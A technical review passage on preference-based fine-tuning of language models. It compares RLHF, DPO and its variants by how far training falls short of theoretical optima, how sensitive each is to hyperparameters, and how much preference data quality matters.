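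Zhang and Ranganath compared the win rate RLHF should reach with the one it did reach, using Pythia-2.8b and two preference datasets. They could calculate the first because the best policy under a KL penalty has a known formula. RLHF fell short even when a perfect oracle supplied the preferences, so errors in a fitted reward model can't explain the gap. The researchers also trained with several objectives of RLHF's type and found that the amount by which training reduced the loss predicted the win rate, but the choice of objective did not.

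The experiment is small, and laboratories have since worked extensively on reinforcement learning, so the shortfall may be smaller now. Even so, when RLHF performs worse than DPO, the cause may be the optimizer rather than an error in the theory of their objectives. Shi, Zhou and colleagues, whose theorems rank the two methods by what their models can represent, also note that the methods differ in convergence rate even when they share a solution. Zhang and Ranganath recommend running RLHF with several random seeds and choosing among DPO's checkpoints by win rate.

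### Rankings that training rarely corrects

For DPO, there is direct evidence of how far training stops from the optimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, a paper on which Zhang and Ranganath were also authors, measured ranking accuracy. This is the share of comparisons in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. (It differs from the accuracy of DPO's implied rewards, which depends on how training has changed the two probabilities.)

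If a share α of people prefer w to l, the exact optimum of either DPO or RLHF satisfies

π⋆(w)/π⋆(l) = π₀(w)/π₀(l) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β).

This formula gives the ranking accuracy that perfect training would achieve. The researchers applied it to Zephyr, Tulu 2, Gemma and Llama 2 Chat, which have about 7 billion parameters each, on the AlpacaFarm dataset.

| | Actual accuracy | Accuracy under perfect training (median over values of β) |
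|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | 40% to 42% | 93% to 99% |
| Corrected for length | 53% to 54% | 73% to 98% |

The gap may overstate how badly optimization fails, because the calculation assumes the models were trained on these comparisons, and they may have been trained on others. A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring accuracy on the training data. The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked incorrectly. The loss fell mostly because the model became more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly.

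They also prove that if the reference policy makes the rejected response e^c times as likely as the preferred response w, the loss on that pair must fall to −log σ(βc) before the order changes. The table shows this loss for β = 0.1. Its last column, which follows from the formula for the optimum, gives the share of people who must prefer w for even perfect training to reverse the order.

| How many times as likely the rejected response is | Loss at which the order reverses | Agreement required |
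|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 150 | 0.47 | 62% |
| 22,000 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 490 million | 0.13 | 88% |
| 5 × 10^21 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

Small differences per token are enough to produce such ratios. Two 100-token responses differ in probability by a factor of 22,000 if each token of one is about 10% less likely than the matching token of the other. Training starts at a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so it can halve the loss on a pair in the fourth row and still leave the two responses in the wrong order.

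The updates also weaken during training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), which builds on this result, points out that a reference policy with the wrong order pushes DPO towards the flat part of the logistic curve. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 in DPO's gradient. By the time the order reverses, the weight has fallen to 0.12 for a pair in the fourth row and 0.007 for one in the last.

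A model with low ranking accuracy can still be good, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues say they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Longer texts have lower probabilities regardless of quality, and a model will probably never write either response in a recorded pair. In a run with Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Later, as the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Training the model closer to the optimum for these data would have made it worse.

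Later work has mostly confirmed the difficulty and proposed changes to the loss. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that minimizing DPO's loss doesn't guarantee a lower ranking error when the model's scores can't change abruptly between similar inputs. Two nearly identical responses then get nearly identical scores, so the loss is about the same whichever one the model ranks higher. The paper shows that such a guarantee requires a minimum gap between scores. It proposes a gap that shrinks for responses with similar meanings, because forcing a model to separate two paraphrases by the full gap would make it unstable.

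*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) tested the influence of the reference policy by deliberately making it worse. It trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate the rejected responses in 20%, 30% or 40% of a dataset, then applied DPO to the remaining comparisons. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was about 17% when 20% of the dataset was used to worsen the model, and 15% to 16% when 30% or 40% was used. Using more of the dataset this way also left fewer comparisons for DPO, so the drop is not entirely due to the reference policy.

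Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can reverse preferences even at the exact minimum of its loss when the policy class can't express the true reward. In that case the optimizer hasn't failed, and longer training would not help.

### Choosing settings by validation loss

Even if training doesn't reach the minimum, a lower loss on held-out comparisons might still indicate a better model. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, over a grid of learning rates and values of β. They scored each model on four chat benchmarks graded by an AI judge and on seven fixed tests of abilities such as mathematics and common sense.

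The settings mattered a great deal. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the model trained with the best combination of settings would beat the one trained with the worst in about 84% of comparisons, whereas DPO's best model would beat the model before preference training in 73%. The worst combinations made the model worse than it was before preference training.

Validation loss was a poor guide to good settings. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the fixed tests, on a scale where 0 is the best setting in the grid and 1 the worst. Across all sizes, the rank correlation between lower loss and better chat results was 0.18. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss produced the worst chat model. That result deserves less weight because a second AI judge ranked the settings at this size very differently (rank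 correlation −0.27). The two judges agreed closely for the four larger sizes.

Part of the trouble is that losses at different values of β aren't comparable. If training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response by e^10, the loss on that pair is 0.64 at β = 0.01 and 0.51 at β = 0.04, although the policy is the same. But even when β was fixed and only the learning rate varied, the correlation with overall performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model and β.

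Settings did not carry over reliably between model sizes or datasets either. The rankings of settings for the two smallest models ran opposite to those for the three larger ones. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the settings chosen on one preference dataset were the worst available on another. Starting training with many settings and evaluating the models early did help. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings already correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90.

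Each setting had only one training run, so some of the differences between neighbouring settings could be due to chance. The best β on the main dataset was also the smallest one tested at every size, so the true optimum may be smaller still. Even so, the study's results make theorems about DPO hard to apply directly. Such theorems include β but usually leave out the learning rate, and they use expected loss to measure progress. In this study, the learning rate had a large effect and a lower loss was a very weak sign of progress.

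### A proof that the optimizer converges

Some theorists prove that the training procedure itself converges, accounting for its errors. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) does this for safe RLHF, a method for finding the most helpful policy that meets a minimum standard of harmlessness. An earlier version worked on language models but had no guaranteed rate of convergence.

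Their first algorithm fits no reward model. It puts a price λ on harm and repeats four steps.

1. From every state, run the current policy once as it is and once with each possible first action.
2. Ask M people which run of each pair is more helpful and which is more harmless, and convert the vote shares into differences in value by inverting the link function.
3. Make actions more likely in proportion to the exponential of their advantage, counting helpfulness plus λ times harmlessness.
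4. Ask M people whether ordinary runs are harmful. Raise λ if the policy falls below the standard, and lower it otherwise.

After T rounds, the average shortfall in helpfulness is at most of order

1/√T + L√(log M / M) + γ^H/(1 − γ).

The first term comes from the optimizer. The second comes from having only M votes on each pair, and the third from stopping each run after H steps, with later rewards discounted by a factor of γ per step. The same bound applies to the average shortfall in harmlessness. This result concerns the best policy overall, whereas many optimization results guarantee only a point where the gradient vanishes.

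The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a policy with a separate parameter for each state-action pair. The algorithm can then improve the policy in one state without affecting the others, which isn't possible with a neural network because it uses the same weights in every state. The proof also assumes that the algorithm can start from any state and that some policy exceeds the safety standard by a fixed amount.

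The number of labels needed is a further obstacle. Liu, Kline and Wei tested the method on a simulated problem with 10 states and 4 actions, where 64 simulated voters per pair did nearly as well as 256. Even with 64 voters, the comparisons alone require 5,120 judgements per round. For a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, a single state would require 6.4 million. The constant L, the steepest slope of the inverted link function, also brings back the exponential factor of earlier bounds. With logistic choices, γ = 0.9 and rewards that use the full range allowed, L is about 22,000.

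A second algorithm shifts the whole policy in a random direction, and people compare runs from before and after the shift, so it needs far fewer comparisons per round. But its optimizer term grows with the number of state-action pairs and shrinks only as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The researchers leave neural policies and tests on language models to future work.

### When the reward model keeps changing

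Convergence is harder to define in iterative RLHF, where developers refit the reward model on the policy's latest responses, because each policy update changes the data used to train the next reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. They show that the gradient of the policy's long-run objective consists of the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed, and a steering term, which accounts for how the policy's responses will change the reward model.

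Standard RLHF leaves out the steering term. In a simplified version, where the reward model learns from direct ratings, the missing correction for a response is

−(learned score − true value) × squared size of the score's gradient.

Suppose a response has a learned score of 3 and a true value of 1, and the squared gradient is 0.5. The correction is −1, which lowers the response's score to 2 for a policy that looks ahead. A policy trained without the correction keeps producing overrated responses. According to Gauthier and colleagues, retraining on these can reinforce the errors instead of removing them, a failure they call alignment collapse.

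Language models meet some of the conditions for this analysis and the earlier convergence proof, but not the most important ones.

| Result | Condition | Do neural networks meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | A separate parameter for each state and action | No |
| Safe RLHF | Some policy exceeds the safety standard by a fixed amount | Plausibly, but this is hard to check |
| Iterative RLHF | Every response has a positive probability | Yes, in principle |
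| Iterative RLHF | The reward model's loss is strongly convex, so it has a single minimum | Not if developers train the whole network |
| Iterative RLHF | The reward model nearly converges before the policy moves on | Only if developers train it for long enough |

Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge the problem with strong convexity. In their language-model experiment, they froze the reward model's main network and trained only its final part. If that part is linear and the loss penalizes large weights, strong convexity holds, but a reward model trained this way can correct fewer of its mistakes. In their smaller simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values, and a larger one often helped standard RLHF substantially. Some apparent optimization failures may therefore be due to a lack of realizability.

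The experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, using another model in place of human annotators. Each round sampled eight responses and trained the policy on the highest-scoring one, with or without a correction for steering. An AI judge then compared the final models on 817 questions.

| Comparison with standard iterative RLHF | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction based on the annotator model's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
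| Correction estimated from successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The first version consulted the annotator model while choosing responses, which gave it information that developers wouldn't have. Some of its lead may reflect this extra information. The second version is the fairer test, and its lead is small. The one-sided p-value is 0.029, which would be 0.057 in a two-sided test. This modestly supports the idea that looking ahead helps, but the theorem behind this idea doesn't show that either version converges when the reward model is a fully trained network.

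## Do methods derived from theory win controlled comparisons?

A loss function derived from theory might produce better models even if training never reaches the solution that its theorem describes. Testing this requires training the same model on the same data and changing only the method. Li (2026) did this for DPO and 19 of its variants in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*.

Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with each method, using five random seeds. The training pairs came from the model's own answers to school mathematics problems in the GSM8K dataset. Each trained model's score was the share of 1,319 test problems it answered correctly. With 19 comparisons against DPO, the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive, so Li divided the threshold by 19 and required a p-value below 0.0026.

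No variant significantly beat plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and only SimPO differed significantly from it, scoring 11.5 points lower. ORPO came closest to beating DPO, leading by 4.1 points (p = 0.013). But ORPO adds supervised training on the preferred answer, and supervised training alone scored 54.4% at this size, so the lead may have little to do with preferences.

Eight of the variants started mainly from a theoretical idea, although the division is rough.

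| Variant | Theoretical idea | Points above or below DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Use self-play to approach the minimax winner | +2.8 |
| IPO | Drop the Bradley-Terry assumption and use a squared loss | +2.6 |
| GPO | Generalize the losses of DPO and IPO | +1.2 |
| RobustDPO | Prepare for the worst case among similar data distributions | +1.1 |
| CDPO | Allow for wrong labels | +1.0 |
| KTO | Model how people weigh gains against losses | +0.7 |
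| EXO | Optimize the KL-penalized objective exactly | −2.2 |
| AlphaPO | Replace KL with another divergence | −8.1 |

The other eleven mostly address practical problems, such as a bias towards long answers or the memory needed to store a reference policy. None of the 20 methods uses χPO's penalty, so the study doesn't test the kind of pessimism that gives χPO its guarantee.

### What five seeds can show

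Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point. That can't be right, because DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If another method's scores vary as much, the true difference would have to be about 8 points for the design to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the corrected threshold, or about 4.6 points at the uncorrected 5% threshold. Without the correction, a 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1 to 7 points. The study therefore rules out very large gains for most variants, but not smaller gains that a developer would want.

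A bug also kept the training data in the same order for every seed, and for 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss. It is unclear why their test scores still varied.

After fixing the bug, Li retrained a few methods with three seeds each. DPO scored between 48.2% and 49.6%, and IPO between 52.0% and 52.5%. The gap of 3.2 points has a p-value of about 0.01 if IPO versus DPO is the only comparison of interest. This is modest evidence for IPO, a theory-derived loss, that the headline result does not show.

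SimPO's poor score probably reflects its settings. Its loss is

−log σ(β × (average log-probability per token of w − the same for l) − γ).

Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. With these settings, the loss on a pair stays above its neutral value of ln 2 until the preferred answer's tokens are, on average, about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched for SimPO's best β between 2.0 and 2.5. At β = 2 and the same γ, the preferred answer's tokens need to be only about 1.3 times as likely.

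The test also favours simple methods. The pairs presumably set correct answers against incorrect ones, so there was little of the disagreement or label noise that several variants are meant to handle. Each run took less than half an hour, which leaves little time for overoptimization. Five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 on MATH, a harder mathematics test, and accuracy on either test is a poor substitute for people's judgements of open-ended answers.

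### Why the ranking changed with model size

Li also compared a smaller group of methods on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. SGRPO, a version of GRPO, is the only online method in the table.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
| Supervised training | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
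| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – | – |

SimPO rose from last place to first at 7 billion parameters, while supervised training fell from the best offline method to the worst. Li attributes the reversal to model size. The 7-billion-parameter runs also trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, but that change made little difference at 3 billion.

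Much of SimPO's rise comes from formatting. The main score counts an answer only if it appears in the required format, which is also why the 3-billion-parameter model scores so badly. Before training, it gets 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under a more lenient rule. With lenient marking at 7 billion parameters, DPO comes first and SimPO drops to fourth of five. Supervised training still comes last, so that part of the reversal doesn't depend on format. The 7-billion-parameter results also come from what were effectively single runs.

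From these results, Li estimates that model size is worth about 50 points, the training paradigm (such as supervised or preference training) about 10, learning online instead of offline about 9, and the loss function about 1. The figure for model size is misleading because the largest untrained model already scores 56 points higher than the smallest, so most of the effect of size doesn't come from preference training. The figure for the loss function is also misleading because it comes from similar methods in the runs with the bug. In the corrected runs, DPO, IPO and KTO differ by 3.2 points, and the four preference methods differ by 5.6 points at 7 billion parameters. The figure for online learning comes from SGRPO's lead over DPO at one size. At 0.5 billion parameters, SGRPO did slightly worse than DPO and cost 46 times as much.

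### What theory says should matter

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, treat DPO, IPO and several other methods as one algorithm with different settings. For each labelled pair, the algorithm computes a margin

m = log(π(w)/μ(w)) − log(π(l)/μ(l)),

and minimizes some loss on m. The normalizing policy μ is the reference policy in DPO and IPO. Other methods use the same value of μ for every response, so it cancels.

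The theorem bounds the KL divergence between the learned policy and a benchmark, which is the policy that minimizes the expected loss on every pair separately. For DPO with Bradley-Terry choices, this is the usual best policy under a KL penalty. The bound contains the factor

√(Cε/c),

where ε is the amount by which training missed the lowest possible loss. C measures how well the data cover the benchmark policy's responses, and c is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises around its minimum. Because ε is in the bound, the theorem doesn't require exact optimization, but a flat loss makes any shortfall more costly.

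The theory favours IPO's squared loss, (βm − 1)², which has the same curvature everywhere and penalizes margins m above 1/β. DPO's logistic loss keeps falling and flattens as the margin grows. The theory also favours normalizing by the reference policy, because that gives a more desirable benchmark, and it requires data that include the kinds of responses a good policy would give.

Agarwal and colleagues varied the loss and the normalizing policy in experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, with a 770-million-parameter model and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. With the logistic loss (DPO), quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss (IPO), it rose about as fast and stayed high. By the end, the average margin was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO, so DPO had multiplied the odds of preferred over rejected summaries by about 10^32 and IPO by about 100. Normalizing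 by the reference policy gave a small, consistent advantage with the squared loss. They did not vary the source of the data.

Agarwal and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in the comparison of bounds. The squared loss recovers the true rewards only if the probability of preferring one response rises linearly with the difference in reward, which is less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model. IPO may therefore come closer to its benchmark than DPO does to its own, yet produce a worse policy.

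### How the predictions did elsewhere

Other comparisons tuned each method and measured quality in ways closer to human preference. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods, each with at least six values of β and four learning rates. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. *PORT* (2024) used GSM8K, like Li, but tuned every method separately.

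| Comparison | Measure | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 1.5B, corrected runs | GSM8K accuracy | 49.1% | 52.2% |
| Li, 7B | GSM8K accuracy | 83.9% | 81.4% |
| *PORT* | GSM8K accuracy | 58.9% | 56.4% |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 8B | Win rate on Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Spangher and colleagues, summaries | Win rate against the starting model | 69% | 69% |
| Spangher and colleagues, dialogues | Win rate against the starting model | 69% | 51% |

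IPO has no general advantage here. The gap on dialogues is too large to be sampling error on 200 prompts. However, the judge was only about 70% accurate, and Spangher and colleagues' version of DPO collected new preferences during training. These results don't contradict the collapse that Agarwal and colleagues observed, because a developer who tunes DPO and stops training in time avoids the flat part of the loss. Similarly, DPO did well in the χPO experiment until training ran too long.

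The prediction about the normalizing policy had less support. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, methods without a reference policy did as well as DPO once each had a tuned β. Performance depended instead on whether the loss compares the two responses. Pairwise losses, including those of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Pointwise losses push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down, regardless of the gap. On Arena-Hard with the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods scored 19.0% to 21.5% and the pointwise ones 13.5% to 17.3%. The difference largely disappeared on summaries, where seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of their comparisons.

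Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt together. This is consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, in which comparisons contain no information about such shifts.

### Changing the data instead

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) changed the preference data while keeping DPO and its settings fixed. They trained eight models on five public datasets and averaged the results of 14 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following.

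| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO (a dataset, not the method) | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The same algorithm barely raised Llama's score with one dataset but raised it by nearly 4 points with another. Djuhera and colleagues then scored every pair with a separate reward model, and in four of the datasets its scores matched the recorded preference for only 70% to 80% of the pairs. Some of the mismatches must be errors by the reward model. The researchers built UltraMix from pairs that did match, also selecting for clear prompts and a balance of tasks. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but all eight models did better when trained on it.

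Its lead is probably overstated. The first version beat TuluDPO by only 0.2 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen. Djuhera and colleagues then added 20,000 pairs to help with the benchmarks where scores had dropped, and tested again on the same benchmarks. Most of the final lead appeared after this addition.

On GSM8K, the five public datasets moved each model's score by about 5.5 points, almost exactly as much as the choice among four preference losses did in Li's 7-billion-parameter runs. This weakens the case for concluding that data matter far more than the loss function, based on comparing the gains above with Li's 1 point for the loss. But the training data were very different, so the GSM8K results don't show that the two choices matter equally.

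Better evidence comes from studies that vary both the data and the loss. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) removed unreliable pairs from four datasets and found that the benefits mostly carried over to seven algorithms other than DPO. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), four alternative losses did worse than DPO on a Llama 3 model, with length-corrected win rates of 4% to 7% against 9% for DPO. A method that accounts for each pair's difficulty reached 14%. These results are consistent with theory, since no loss can make up for good responses missing from the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found, in both its analysis and its experiments, that the quality of the preferred responses matters most and that of the rejected ones much less.

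A developer with a mediocre dataset and a tuned version of DPO should therefore probably work on the data first.

### Whether a laboratory would adopt a proven method

Methods derived from theory usually show a small or uncertain gain over well-tuned DPO, but there are exceptions. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), a method derived from regret beat DPO by more than one standard deviation on most mathematics benchmarks. The five seeds changed only how the trained models sampled answers, so the result doesn't show that retraining would give the same lead. The choice of loss can also matter on hard tasks. On a physical reasoning test in *CaveBench* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model scored 57.2% on both training seeds when trained with SimPO, and 47.8% and 50.3% when trained with KTO.

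Tuning adds to the cost. *Pre-DPO*'s search procedure requires 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO, which has an extra setting. At Li's costs, 20 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model come to about $330, but a laboratory training its largest model may be able to afford only a few. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) warns that earlier researchers may have tuned their baselines too little, which gives laboratories reason to distrust published gains. A theory that supplied good settings in advance would therefore be valuable. *ξ-DPO* (2026) tries to do this for SimPO by replacing its two settings with one that developers can calculate from the data.

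Some methods with proven guarantees are easier to add to existing code than others. Li's software includes 51 algorithms, and adding another offline method mostly means writing a new loss function. Algorithms that plan their exploration or search over all plausible reward functions are much harder to add. Kang and Oh note in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* that some of the more tractable offline algorithms are unstable in training.

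The best reason to adopt a method with theoretical guarantees may be that it protects against failures, but this protection adds little when tests would catch them. If a run collapses, as DPO's did after 2,000 steps, a developer who evaluates checkpoints can go back to an earlier one.

Average scores can miss rarer failures, because a test may include few or none of the prompts that cause them. Spangher and colleagues found a more obvious failure, in which some models earned high rewards even though their outputs had collapsed into repetition. One model answered a request for a summary by repeating the same word fragment.

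A bound on average regret doesn't exclude rare disasters. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with an average regret of 0.01 could still give the worst possible answer to one prompt in 100. χPO's penalty is more relevant to this risk than the bound is, because it restrains rare responses far more tightly than the KL penalty does. A developer can also use a check that requires no new labels to find rare responses that have become too common, by sampling from the trained policy and comparing each response's probability with its probability under the reference policy.
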